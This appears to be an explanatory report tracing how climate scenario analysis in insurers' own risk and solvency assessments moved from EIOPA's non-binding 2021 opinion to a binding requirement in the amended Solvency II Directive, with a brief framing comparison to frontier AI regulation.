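# Climate scenario analysis in the amended Solvency II Directive: from supervisory guidance to legal duty, and what it suggests for frontier AI

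## What is an insurer's own risk assessment, and how are EU rules for it made?

Solvency II is the European Union's prudential law for insurers and reinsurers. It governs how much capital they hold, how they manage risk and what they report to supervisors, so that they can still pay policyholders after heavy losses. Its central text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), has applied since 1 January 2016. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) amends that text to require climate scenario analysis from 30 January 2027. An insurer whose exposure to climate risk is material, meaning large enough to matter for its decisions, will have to analyse how at least two long-term warming scenarios would affect its business.

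In April 2021, before the law required insurers to analyse climate scenarios, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU body that coordinates national insurance supervisors, asked those supervisors to expect such analyses from insurers. The request is in EIOPA's *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios* (2021), which is not binding. Regulators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a comparable choice between guidance and binding duties to assess risk, so the insurance case is of some interest to them too.

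EIOPA in 2021, and later the legislators, placed climate scenarios in the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), an insurer's regular assessment of its own risks and of the capital it needs for them. They did so because of the limits of another Solvency II calculation, the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR).

### What the capital requirement measures

The SCR is the capital an insurer must hold against losses over one year. Article 101 of the directive, as given on EIOPA's online rulebook page *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, defines it as the Value-at-Risk of the insurer's basic own funds (in essence, its surplus of assets over liabilities) at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. If L is the fall in own funds over the next twelve months, the SCR is the amount x for which P(L ≤ x) = 0.995. An insurer that holds exactly x should expect a loss larger than x in about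 one year out of 200.

Insurers calculate the figure with a standard formula or, if the supervisor approves, an internal model. The calculation must cover all quantifiable risks, including at least underwriting risk (claims higher than the insurer allowed for), market risk, credit risk and operational risk. It covers existing contracts and the new business the insurer expects to write over the following twelve months. Article 101 defines operational risk to include legal risks but exclude reputation risks and risks from strategic decisions.

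Because the SCR looks only one year ahead, it captures little of a risk that grows slowly. In an invented example, an insurer covers houses on a low-lying coast with one-year policies, and flood is its only risk. At today's sea level its one-in-200-year loss, and therefore its SCR, is €100 million. Suppose that warming raises this loss by 2% a year, in constant prices and with the same houses insured. The trend adds at most €2 million to an SCR calculated today, which could easily be smaller than the uncertainty in a flood model. After thirty years the loss is 100 × 1.02³⁰, or about €181 million, but today's SCR includes at most one year of that increase.

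This calculation is correct, and if the insurer repeated it every year, the result would rise with the risk and reach €181 million when the risk did. The insurer can also help protect its solvency by raising prices at each renewal and leaving the coast if customers refuse to pay, but its business could still suffer. Higher prices or stricter terms may shrink the market, as EIOPA noted in 2021, when insurance covered only 35% of the losses from extreme weather across Europe. Reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves) may also become harder to get. An insurer that wants to change where or what it sells therefore needs to know about the thirty-year path well before the capital figure reflects it.

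### What the ORSA adds

Article 45 of the directive requires every insurer to conduct an ORSA as part of its risk management. EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, also a rulebook page, contains the article as it stood before the 2025 amendments. The insurer must estimate its overall solvency needs, given its risk profile, approved risk limits and business strategy. It must also assess whether it complies at all times, not only on reporting dates, with the capital requirements and the rules on technical provisions (the reserves for what it owes policyholders). It must also examine how far its risk profile departs from the assumptions underlying the SCR. This comparison matters for a firm like the coastal insurer because a standard formula cannot fit every portfolio equally well.

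The ORSA has no one-year limit. An insurer must be able to identify and assess the risks it faces in the short and long term, including those to which it "could be exposed". It chooses its own methods, which must be proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of its risks, and it must demonstrate the methods it uses. The assessment must be an integral part of the business strategy, and management must take it into account in strategic decisions. The supervisor receives the results of each assessment.

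The older text required an ORSA "regularly". The amended Article 45 requires insurers to perform one every year, and without delay after any significant change in their risk profile. Small and non-complex insurers and certain captives (insurers that cover the risks of their own corporate group) may do so every two years unless the supervisor requires it more often. In the assessment, insurers must now also consider the macroeconomic situation and possible developments in financial markets, and assess whether they could pay what they owe when it falls due, even under stressed conditions.

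Article 45(7) explicitly rules out using an ORSA to set a capital requirement. A supervisor can adjust the SCR only by separate routes, such as the capital add-on under Article 37, which has its own conditions. So the coastal insurer could report a ruinous thirty-year flood scenario in its ORSA without any change to its SCR. The scenario can, however, directly change the insurer's planning and what the supervisor knows about the insurer.

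The legislators explained their choice in recital 31 of the 2025 directive. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles; they give reasons and help with interpretation, but create no duties on their own.) The European Parliament and Council considered that insurers can take better account of some risks, including climate change, in the ORSA, because these risks are difficult to quantify or materialise over a period longer than the one used to calibrate the SCR. The flood example illustrates the longer period. Difficulty in quantifying a risk is a problem even within a single year, because the SCR is calculated from quantifiable risks, and a risk without a credible probability distribution has no credible 99.5% point. In the ORSA, insurers can describe such a risk as a scenario without giving it a probability.

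### Physical risk and transition risk

Supervisors distinguish two sources of climate risk. EIOPA took its definitions, with one change of wording, from the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on how companies should report climate-related information.

Physical risks arise from the physical effects of climate change. They are acute when they come from particular events, such as storms, floods, fires or heatwaves, and chronic when they come from longer-term shifts, such as rising seas, scarcer water or less productive land. The coastal insurer faces both, because rising seas make each flood worse.

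Transition risks arise from the move to a low-carbon and climate-resilient economy. A government may put a price on carbon, or a court may hold a company liable for failing to adapt. Cleaner technology may displace dirtier technology. Customers' preferences may change, and a firm with a reputation for damaging the climate may struggle to keep its customers, staff and investors. The Commission had called the risks from changing customer preferences "market risks". EIOPA renamed them "market sentiment risks" because "market risk" in Solvency II already means the risk of losses from movements in asset prices and interest rates.

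As a first approximation, physical risk affects an insurer's claims and transition risk affects its investments, but each can affect both. A flood can also damage a factory whose bonds the insurer owns, and a lawsuit over emissions can lead to a claim under a liability policy the insurer has sold. EIOPA therefore translates both kinds of risk into the usual prudential categories: underwriting, market, credit and counterparty, operational, reputational and strategic risk. Article 101 excludes reputational and strategic risks from operational risk in the SCR, so part of climate risk has no obvious place in the capital figure, whatever the time horizon.

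Some climate risks can also materialise quickly. Extreme weather is already changing, and a carbon tax or a technological breakthrough could suddenly cut the value of carbon-intensive assets. Financial markets may also reprice these assets now because they expect a transition later. A one-year measure can in principle capture such shocks if the insurer has a basis for estimating them. The argument for the ORSA is therefore strongest for climate risks that develop gradually or are hard to quantify.

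### The ladder of EU rules

Practitioners sort the EU texts that can set an insurer's duties into levels, which differ greatly in legal force. Level 1 is the directive itself, Level 2 is the Commission's detailed, binding acts under it, and Level 3 is EIOPA's guidelines and other non-binding texts, also known as soft law.

| Level | Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | Does it bind? |
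|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directive | The Commission proposes; Parliament and Council adopt | Member states | Yes, as to the result; it reaches insurers through national law |
| 2 | Delegated regulation | The Commission | Insurers and supervisors across the EU | Yes, directly |
| 2 | Technical standard | EIOPA drafts; the Commission adopts | Insurers and supervisors | Yes, once the Commission has adopted it |
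| 3 | Guideline | EIOPA | National supervisors or insurers | No, but supervisors must comply or explain |
| 3 | Opinion | EIOPA | National supervisors or EU institutions | No |

**Directive and transposition.** A directive is addressed to member states, which must write its duties into national law, a step called transposition. Article 45 states that every insurer "shall conduct" an ORSA, but this duty reaches insurers through national law. Transposition also explains the long gap between a directive's adoption and its first effects. The Parliament and the Council adopted Solvency II in November 2009, member states had until 31 March 2015 to transpose it, and it applied to insurers from 1 January 2016. A directive may also leave some choices to member states. For example, the 2025 act requires an audit of the balance sheet that insurers publish in their yearly solvency report. It exempts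 small and non-complex insurers, but a member state may extend the requirement to them.

**Delegated regulation.** The legislators often leave detail to the Commission, which can act only within the mandate the directive gives it. A regulation needs no transposition and applies in the same words in every member state. The Commission put its delegated rules for Solvency II in a single act, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35. Recital 55 of the 2025 directive keeps this arrangement, so new mandates lead to amendments of that regulation rather than to separate regulations.

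**Technical standards.** EIOPA drafts these standards and the Commission adopts them, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1094/2010* (2010), which founded EIOPA. EIOPA normally holds a public consultation and analyses costs and benefits before sending its draft to the Commission, which has three months to decide whether to adopt it. If the Commission wants changes, it returns the draft with reasons, and EIOPA has six weeks to respond. The Commission may then adopt the standard with its own amendments or reject it. Regulatory technical standards (RTS) fill in the substance of a duty, and the Parliament or the Council can block them after adoption. Implementing technical standards set out how a duty applies in practice, for example through the templates insurers use for reporting. Neither kind may involve strategic decisions or policy choices.

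A mandate for a technical standard does not guarantee that one will be adopted. The Commission can take longer than the three months allowed if it informs the Parliament and the Council, and it can decline to adopt the standard. EIOPA's draft has no binding force until the Commission adopts it.

EIOPA issues **guidelines** alone, to make supervision consistent across the EU. It describes them as not legally binding, but Article 16 of its founding regulation requires supervisors and insurers to "make every effort to comply". Under a "comply or explain" procedure, each national supervisor must confirm within two months of a guideline's publication whether it complies or intends to, and must give EIOPA its reasons if not. EIOPA then publishes the non-compliance and may also publish the reasons. Supervisors therefore do most of the explaining, since insurers have to report on their own compliance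 only if the guideline requires it.

In practice, EIOPA's non-binding guidelines can reach an insurer as routine demands from its own supervisor. Under EIOPA's *Compliance and Reporting Rules* (2015), supervisors that comply with the guidelines should build them into their own regulatory or supervisory framework. Austria's financial market supervisor, the FMA, lists the guidelines on its website and marks its own compliance beside them. Supervisors do sometimes refuse to comply. EIOPA's *Questions and answers on the non-compliance of the National Bank of Slovakia* deals with one refusal, over a recommendation, which works like a guideline but can address a single supervisor or firm.

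**Opinions.** EIOPA can address an opinion to the EU institutions, to give its view on a matter within its field, or to national supervisors. In its overview of its legal instruments, EIOPA describes opinions to supervisors as a remedy for supervisory practices that diverge because authorities interpret the rules differently. These opinions interpret existing duties. The comply-or-explain procedure of Article 16 covers only guidelines and recommendations, so a supervisor that disregards an opinion does not have to notify EIOPA within two months or give reasons. EIOPA chose this instrument for climate scenarios in 2021. It addressed the opinion to national supervisors and did not instruct insurers directly.

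## What did supervisors ask for before the law did, and did insurers comply?

When EIOPA published its opinion in April 2021, few insurers used climate scenarios in their ORSAs. By 2024 most of the insurers it examined did so, although no EU law yet required scenarios. The non-binding opinion may not explain all of the increase, because EIOPA examined a much smaller group of mostly larger insurers the second time, and binding rules on sustainability risks had taken effect in between.

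### What insurers did before the opinion

To learn what insurers were already doing, EIOPA sent an information request to the supervisors of all thirty countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The supervisors analysed the 2019 ORSAs of 1,682 insurers. These were about three quarters of all insurers under Solvency II and held over 80% of both the life and the non-life market. EIOPA found that 13% of the ORSAs referred to climate change scenarios. It called this figure an upper limit because in many countries it also included ORSAs that mentioned or assessed climate risk without analysing a scenario.

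Few insurers had quantified the risk. Among the ORSAs that described some climate analysis, 58% contained only qualitative analysis, 20% only quantitative and 22% both. If these were the same ORSAs that made up the 13%, at most about 5.5% of the whole sample contained any quantitative climate analysis.

Most of the calculations concerned physical risk to non-life claims. One insurer raised its loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) by 5% a year in the lines of business that climate change affects. Another used a pathway of very high greenhouse gas concentrations from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and increased its flood losses by 38%. EIOPA found many of the analyses hard to distinguish from the natural catastrophe scenarios that insurers run anyway. Few insurers linked their figures to a path of emissions or temperatures, and most looked one to five years ahead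 or gave no period. One insurer, a rare exception, tested its investments against warming of 1.5°C, 2°C and 3°C from 2018 to 2033.

Insurers said they had not gone further because they lacked data on future physical risks, found the many drivers of climate risk hard to quantify, and usually planned their ORSAs over three to five years. Some considered climate risk immaterial because of their business model or their reinsurance. Yet EIOPA cited a survey by the Sustainable Insurance Forum, a network of insurance supervisors, in which 72% of insurers expected climate change to affect their business. Only 15–20% had begun or planned to follow the main international recommendations on climate disclosure.

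### What EIOPA asked supervisors to expect

EIOPA first published its expectations in October 2020, in its *draft Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change* (2020), and took comments for three months. In *Insurers warn EIOPA against prescriptiveness in ORSA climate risk requirements*, Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, objected that the draft was too prescriptive. It agreed that insurers should take a forward-looking approach to managing climate risk, but it wanted only insurers with material climate risks to do scenario analysis, and it wanted the decision left to the insurer.

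The final opinion meets the first of these demands but only partly meets the second. An insurer without material climate risk does not have to analyse the scenarios, but supervisors should expect it to explain how it concluded that the risk is not material.

The insurer starts by identifying its material climate risks. In Solvency II, a risk is material if ignoring it could influence the decisions or judgement of the people who use the information, which for an ORSA means the insurer's board and relevant staff. EIOPA asked for both qualitative and quantitative analysis. An insurer could first identify which climate risks affect its claims, investments and strategy, and then measure its exposure, for example through the carbon footprint of its assets or the location of the buildings it covers.

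The assessment has to look ahead, because a place that is safe from flooding today may flood once the sea has risen. EIOPA also warned insurers not to dismiss physical risks too early on the grounds that reinsurance currently covers them. The coastal insurer in the earlier example might have excellent reinsurance this year but be unable to afford it in twenty years.

**Time horizon.** EIOPA asked for analysis of short-term and long-term risks. As examples of suitable horizons, it gave five to ten years for the short term, thirty for the medium term and eighty for the long term. Even the short-term horizon is longer than the three to five years that insurers commonly used.

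Where climate risks are material, supervisors should expect the insurer to test them, "where appropriate", against at least two long-term scenarios: one in which global warming stays below 2°C, and preferably at or below 1.5°C, and one in which it exceeds 2°C. Both scenarios came from the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on climate reporting, which were also non-binding. EIOPA's *Public Statement on the monitoring exercise on the use of climate change* (2025) later described the second scenario as one in which temperatures "significantly exceed" 2°C, but the opinion does not use the word "significantly".

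The two scenarios were meant to test whether an insurer's strategy would hold up under different futures, so EIOPA wanted them to cover a wide enough range of physical and transition risks. Insurers could choose another combination of temperatures if it suited their exposures better, and they could build their own scenarios or adapt published ones.

EIOPA wanted the depth of an insurer's analysis to match the size, nature and complexity of its climate risks, and to improve over time. The opinion contains no size threshold. Inexperienced insurers could start with a largely qualitative analysis. Long-term projections could be less precise than the rest of the ORSA, and insurers with no new material exposures could update them less than once a year. EIOPA acknowledged that risk management costs weigh more heavily on small insurers, although those active in only a few local markets may also have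 simpler risks to analyse. It expected the benefits to outweigh the costs but did not estimate the costs directly.

**Reporting.** The insurer should present its work in its ORSA report, which goes to the supervisor and is not public. The report should list the material exposures and explain how the insurer judged materiality, including any conclusion that climate risk is not material. It should also give the methods, main assumptions and results of the scenario analysis. EIOPA said that after two years it would begin to monitor how supervisors applied the opinion.

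EIOPA maintained that the opinion created no new duty and only confirmed and clarified the existing rules on the ORSA. The link to existing rules gave the opinion more weight than its legal form suggests. An insurer could ignore the two scenarios without breaking any rule about scenarios, but it might then struggle to show its supervisor that it had met the binding duty to assess its long-term risks.

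### The binding rules of 2022

On 21 April 2021, two days after EIOPA published the opinion, the European Commission adopted binding rules on sustainability risks more broadly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1256* (2021), a Level 2 act, amends the existing Solvency II delegated regulation. The Commission delayed its application to 2 August 2022 to give insurers and supervisors time to adapt.

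The regulation defines a sustainability risk as an environmental, social or governance event or condition that could reduce the value of an investment or have a negative impact on the value of a liability. Flood damage to insured homes falls within this definition, and so does a corruption scandal at a company whose shares the insurer owns. Insurers had to make changes in five areas:

- **Policies.** They had to integrate sustainability risks into their written policies on underwriting, reserving and investment risk, and into other risk policies where relevant.
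- **Risk management.** The staff responsible for risk management had to identify and assess sustainability risks. The insurer then had to include the risks they found when it assessed its overall solvency needs, which is part of the ORSA.
- **Actuarial work.** The actuaries had to consider sustainability risks in their opinion on the insurer's underwriting policy.
- **Pay.** The insurer's pay policy had to include information on how it takes account of the integration of sustainability risks in risk management.
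- **Investment.** Insurers had to take sustainability risks into account under the prudent person principle, which allows them to invest only in assets whose risks they can properly understand and manage. They also had to consider the long-term effects of their own investments on the environment and society.

Supervisors expected insurers to prove their compliance with documents. In Malta, the MFSA told insurers in its *Circular on Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1256 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2022) to have their boards approve the updated policies and to keep the policies ready for inspection.

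The regulation made it much harder for insurers to leave climate risk out of an ORSA, but it does not mention climate scenarios or specify temperatures or a time horizon for the assessment. An insurer could include flood risk in its underwriting policy, assess it over the next three years and still fall well short of the 2021 opinion.

EIOPA published guidance on that larger task on 2 August 2022, the day the regulation began to apply. Nearly all respondents to the 2020 consultation had commented on the draft's practical advice about scenarios, and EIOPA decided to expand it. The resulting *Application guidance on climate change materiality assessments and climate change scenarios* (2022) is optional. It was meant to lower costs, particularly for small and mid-sized insurers, and to make the information insurers report easier to compare. Before publishing it, EIOPA consulted the public and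 ran a pilot exercise. The guidance illustrates the steps with invented life and non-life companies. A binding rule alone would not have helped insurers with the practical difficulties they had described in their 2019 ORSAs, such as gaps in knowledge and the problem of quantifying so many risk drivers.

### What EIOPA found in 2024

EIOPA carried out its monitoring exercise in 2024 and published the main findings on 23 July 2025. In its public statement, EIOPA reported "a clear and very positive shift", with most insurers in the exercise now including climate scenarios in their ORSAs and considering both physical and transition risks. The statement does not give a percentage.

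EIOPA (2025) wrote in the announcement accompanying the statement that most of these insurers included climate change "risk assessments". This is a weaker claim than the statement's, because an insurer can assess a risk without using a scenario. EIOPA was also judging the results of its own policy.

The two exercises covered very different groups of insurers:

| | First exercise | Monitoring exercise |
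|---|---|---|
| Period | ORSAs from 2019 | Exercise carried out in 2024 |
| Share of all insurers | About 75% (1,682 insurers) | About 26% |
| Share of the market | Over 80% | About 85% |
| Use of climate scenarios | At most 13% of ORSAs | "Most insurers" in the exercise |

The second group was weighted towards large firms. If 26% of insurers hold 85% of the market, they are on average about sixteen times as large as the remaining 74%. The same calculation for the first exercise gives a ratio of about 1.3. Larger insurers can more easily afford specialist staff and models, so the share using scenarios would probably have been above 13% in the second group even if no insurer had changed its practice.

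A rough calculation suggests that the use of scenarios did rise. If 1,682 insurers were three quarters of the total, there were about 2,240 insurers, and the 26% that EIOPA covered in 2024 would be about 580. The 13% ceiling for 2019 amounts to about 220 insurers. Even if all 220 were among those 580, at most 38% of that group used scenarios in 2019, against more than half in 2024. The real rise was probably larger, because the 2019 figure was an upper limit and some of the 220 were probably smaller firms outside that group. The calculation assumes that the total number of insurers changed little and that few of the insurers missing from the first exercise used scenarios.

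The figures show much less about the market as a whole. If just over half of the 580 used scenarios in 2024 and no other insurer did, users would make up about 13% of all insurers, the upper bound for 2019. This extreme case is unlikely, but the published data do not rule it out. EIOPA noted that it may need further work to assess smaller insurers.

The analysis had also improved. Many insurers now used quantitative methods, and a growing number linked the results to specific management actions. Many took their scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, while others used assumptions closer to their own circumstances.

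EIOPA also found serious weaknesses. Insurers differed widely in how they judged materiality, and in several cases countries with comparable exposures reported different results. EIOPA did not think differences in risk could fully explain this, and suspected that insurers were using different thresholds, methods or levels of ambition. Under the opinion, an insurer that finds its climate risk immaterial does not have to analyse the scenarios, so a lenient materiality assessment can spare it most of the work.

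Insurers also reported that they lacked reliable, detailed and standardised data. Some therefore simplified their analysis or relied on qualitative assumptions, which could make their results less reliable.

Many insurers still struggled to look beyond the usual ORSA period. They blamed gaps in the data, uncertain models and a poor fit with business planning, much the same obstacles that insurers had described in their 2019 ORSAs. In parts of the market, climate risks still had little influence on strategy and capital planning. The opinion's main addition to ordinary risk assessment was the long horizon, so compliance was weakest where EIOPA had asked for the greatest change. An insurer counted among the "most" could still have only a limited analysis of the decades ahead.

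### Did the soft law work?

The opinion probably contributed to the rise, but the evidence cannot show by how much. EIOPA has data from two points in time, five years apart, and no comparable group of EU insurers that the opinion did not cover. Several other things changed over the same period.

Some growth was likely in any case. In their 2019 ORSAs, a number of insurers wrote that they were working on quantitative scenarios or intended to. The tools also improved. The NGFS released its first climate scenarios in June 2020, too late for the 2019 assessments. They were free, so an insurer that lacked the expertise to build its own scenario could start from one of them, and by 2024 many insurers relied on NGFS scenarios.

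The delegated regulation is a stronger rival explanation, because from August 2022 it required insurers to include sustainability risks in their solvency assessments. It can explain the increase in climate risk assessments in ORSAs, which is much of what EIOPA's announcement described. It explains the use of scenarios less well, because it did not require them.

Evidence from Germany also suggests that insurers were responding to more than the regulation. In June 2022, before the regulation applied, Wolfgang Koch, a risk manager at the reinsurer Deutsche Rückversicherung, gave a talk on climate scenarios in the ORSA. He noted that they were due to appear in ORSA reports for the first time that year, and that the German supervisor, BaFin, had raised the matter repeatedly (Koch 2022, *Accounting for climate-change scenarios in the ORSA*).

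Pressure from national supervisors like BaFin is only partly a rival cause, because EIOPA addressed its opinion to them and the opinion could reach insurers through their pressure. Soon after the opinion was published, Sinéad Clarke and Orlaith Lehane of the consultancy Milliman predicted in *EIOPA opinion* (2021) that insurers would come under such pressure in 2021 and 2022, because EIOPA's monitoring could begin in April 2023.

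Several supervisors did apply such pressure:

- In Luxembourg, the insurance supervisor (the CAA) reviewed ORSA reports submitted from 2019 to 2021. According to Mondaq's *ESG in the insurance sector*, it noted growing awareness of climate risk but found that insurers still had work to do on scenarios specific to their own business. It announced that it expected more depth in future reports.
- In Ireland, the central bank issued climate guidance of its own. Mondaq's *Publication of the Central Bank's final guidance for Irish (re)insurers* describes materiality assessment as a key component of that guidance and notes that insurers may wish to consult EIOPA's guidance when they carry it out.
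- In Germany, BaFin found that only 25% of insurers used climate stress tests and scenario analyses, and held talks about methods with some of the more advanced firms.

The GDV, the German insurers' trade association, describes scenario analysis as a requirement that supervisors have imposed on companies, although the opinion was not binding.

Some supervisors might have acted without EIOPA. The Dutch central bank, for example, had published a stress test of the transition to cleaner energy in 2018, and EIOPA cited it in the opinion. But the Irish reference to EIOPA's guidance suggests that EIOPA influenced at least the methods national supervisors recommended.

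Insurers in countries with similar exposures reached different conclusions about whether climate risk was material. The delegated regulation cannot by itself explain this, because its wording was the same across the EU. Differences in national supervision might, since EIOPA found that some supervisors had developed their work on climate risk further than others. But differences in national data could produce the same pattern, and EIOPA wanted more work on the causes before drawing conclusions.

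Large insurers also had reasons outside the ORSA to build climate scenarios. The EU's sustainability reporting standards for companies call for them too, and PwC's *Aktuelle CSRD-Berichterstattung* considers these requirements to match the new ones in Solvency II. All but three of the insurers it examined used scenarios from the NGFS or the IPCC in their sustainability reports. An insurer that has built a scenario for one report can reuse much of the work in another. This overlap matters for EIOPA's results because the 2024 exercise covered mainly large firms.

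Finally, insurers had good reason to expect the guidance to become law. EIOPA said in its opinion that the Commission was reviewing the Solvency II Directive and that EIOPA's own expectations would become more standardised. In 2021, the Commission committed to putting climate scenarios into the directive. An insurer that expected a legal duty within a few years could save itself trouble by starting early, and the opinion gave it a good idea of what to prepare. EIOPA did not report why insurers had adopted scenarios, so its findings cannot show how many would have followed the opinion if they had not expected a law.

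## How did climate scenarios get into the Directive?

On 6 July 2021, 78 days after EIOPA published its opinion, the European Commission promised to make climate scenario analysis a legal duty. EIOPA did not plan to start monitoring the opinion until 2023, and the negotiators settled the new Article 45a before EIOPA had examined how insurers were responding to it.

### Why the Commission wanted a law

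Much of the Commission's early interest was in capital. In August 2018 it asked EIOPA for advice, including on where the standard formula took too little account of the climate risk in insurers' investments. EIOPA gave that advice in its *Opinion on Sustainability within Solvency II* (2019). In December 2019 the Commission published the European Green Deal, the EU's plan to reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The plan included a broader commitment to better integrate the management of climate and environmental risks into the EU's prudential rules.

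A general review of Solvency II, which the law already required, gave the Commission the opportunity to add climate scenarios. Climate was a small part of the review. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)581* (2021) is mostly about other problems, such as low interest rates, volatile solvency figures, burdens on small insurers and the failure of insurers operating across borders. The Commission expected the whole package to release up to €90 billion of insurers' capital in the short term.

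The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2021) sets out the argument for naming climate risk in the Directive. Solvency II required insurers to take all their risks into account, but the Directive named several kinds of risk and left out climate. Climate risks also often appear in other forms, such as market losses or higher claims. Commission staff thought that insurers might therefore be unsure whether and where to include them, and might manage them badly as a result. The Commission also considered lowering capital requirements for green investments but preferred to strengthen the rules on risk management.

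This argument is weaker than it looks. When the Commission proposed the new Directive in September 2021, the gap existed at Level 1, but the Commission's delegated regulation of April 2021 was about to close it at Level 2, except that the regulation did not require scenarios.

The review was well advanced before EIOPA's opinion appeared on 19 April 2021. A month earlier, the Commission had sent its draft impact assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the internal body that checks the quality of such assessments. The board discussed the draft on 21 April and approved it on 23 April. The Commission was therefore not waiting for the guidance to produce results, though it may have chosen climate scenarios only after March, since it revised the assessment after the board approved it.

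### The promise and the proposal

The Commission made its promise of 6 July in its *Strategy for Financing the Transition to a Sustainable Economy*. According to recital 7 of the final Directive, the strategy already committed the Commission to integrating sustainability risks consistently into insurers' risk management "by requiring climate change scenario analysis by insurers".

The text followed on 22 September 2021, in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Its Article 45a closely resembled EIOPA's opinion. An insurer would first have to assess whether its exposure to climate risk was material and, if so, analyse at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2°C and one with warming above it. Unlike the opinion, the proposal set a maximum of three years between analyses and exempted "low-risk profile undertakings"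 from the scenarios. EIOPA had asked only that the depth of the analysis match the insurer's risks.

The proposal changed little for the largest firms. InsuranceERM's *European Commission to mandate climate scenario analysis in Solvency II* (2021), published the day before the proposal appeared, noted that larger EU insurers already had to run climate scenarios and stress tests. The new duty would extend the practice to most of the market.

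The Commission postponed the harder question of whether to change capital requirements. It proposed that EIOPA explore by 2023 whether assets associated with environmental or social objectives should receive different capital treatment, and regularly review how the standard formula measures natural catastrophe risk.

### What insurers, actuaries and campaigners wanted

Insurers accepted climate scenarios in principle but argued about the details. AMICE, which represents mutual and cooperative insurers, had set out the main concern in *Consultation on draft supervisory opinion* (2021), its response to EIOPA's draft. It argued that the ORSA should remain the insurer's own assessment. In its view, a common scenario might help supervisors study the whole sector, but the scenarios in an ORSA should fit the individual insurer's risks, and an insurer should need them only if the effect on its business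 was material.

Insurance Europe took a similar line on the legislation in its *Views on the integration of sustainability risks in Solvency II* (December 2022). It supported putting scenario analysis into the ORSA, provided that the rules were not too prescriptive and low-risk insurers were exempt. The Commission's text already exempted low-risk insurers and was largely unprescriptive, since it left the choice of models and the detail of the scenarios to insurers. Insurance Europe objected much more strongly to transition plans, which some members of the European Parliament wanted to add. It argued that other EU laws would already regulate these plans and that a second set of rules could conflict with the first.

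ShareAction (2021), which campaigns for responsible investment, thought the proposal too weak. It welcomed the scenarios as a first step but criticised the Commission for leaving out sustainability risks other than climate. It wanted insurers to assess how their business affects the planet and society, as well as how climate change affects their business. It considered the proposal less demanding than the guidance for insurers from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international body that set voluntary reporting standards. It also accused the Commission of putting off the decision on capital.

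The investor network PRI was more favourable. It expected that the requirement would embed forward-looking analysis in insurers' risk assessments, and asked for further guidance, in line with the TCFD's, on how to carry out the analysis. It also suggested higher capital requirements for new fossil fuel investments.

The Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE position on the debate about whether to add additional text* (2022) reported that, by late 2022, participants in the legislative discussions had challenged the plan to give climate risk more weight. Some apparently believed that Solvency II already covered it implicitly. The association, which represents over 27,000 actuaries through its national members, thought it would be a mistake to rely on implicit coverage. National supervisors might take different approaches, and the EU might then have to legislate anyway. Some firms might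 ignore climate risk or resist supervisors who pressed them on it.

The last point is a direct argument against relying on guidance, because insurers can more easily resist a supervisor that has only an opinion to rely on. But the association was predicting this, and its only evidence about insurers' behaviour was EIOPA's finding from the 2019 ORSAs, which predated the opinion.

### What the Council and Parliament changed

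The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 17 June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States agrees position on revision of ‘Solvency II’ Directive* (2022). Its main stated worry was again capital. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a note prepared for the ministers, reports that the governments' ambassadors wanted to ensure that the reform would not increase capital charges across the EU or in any member state. Climate scenarios did not directly threaten that aim, because supervisors cannot use an ORSA to set a capital requirement. This probably made Article 45a easier for governments to accept than the capital measures that campaigners wanted.

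Members of the European Parliament's economic affairs committee proposed different changes. One amendment from August 2022, recorded by Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, would have deleted the recital about the Commission's promise. Chris MacManus, an Irish member of the Left group, wanted to make scenario analysis the default. In his version of the recital on scenarios, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Chris MACMANUS related to 2021/0295(COD)*, insurers would have to analyse the scenarios unless they could prove that they had no material exposure. Paul Tang, a Dutch social democrat, proposed transition plans in line with the EU's climate law, as Parltrack's *60 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2021/0295(COD)* shows.

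Neither the deletion nor MacManus's reversal survived. The committee's 2023 report, prepared by the German conservative Markus Ferber, focused on the rules around Article 45a. According to the summary on Parltrack, the committee wanted insurers to consider environmental, social and governance risks over the short, medium and long term, and to draw up specific plans with quantifiable targets. It also wanted EIOPA to report on how insurers assess the risks of biodiversity loss.

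Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in December 2023. Parliament approved the agreed text in April 2024 by 549 votes to 56, with 9 abstentions. Article 45a came through the negotiations with few changes:

| | Proposal, September 2021 | Final text, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses materiality | Every insurer | Every insurer |
| Lower scenario | Warming below 2°C | Warming below 2°C |
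| Higher scenario | Warming of 2°C or more | Warming "significantly higher" than 2°C |
| Maximum interval between analyses | Three years | Three years |
| Review of scenarios | At least every three years | At least every three years, considering how earlier tools and principles performed |
| Exempt from scenarios | Low-risk profile undertakings | Small and non-complex undertakings |

The change to the higher scenario closed a loophole. Under the proposal, an insurer could have complied by comparing warming of 1.9°C with warming of 2°C, and learned almost nothing about how its business would fare in different futures. The final wording rules this out, although it does not specify how far above 2°C the second scenario must be.

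The exempt group's new name puts more emphasis on size, but recital 14 still describes the membership criteria as "risk-based". The law's three-year limit on the interval is unchanged from the Commission's 2021 proposal.

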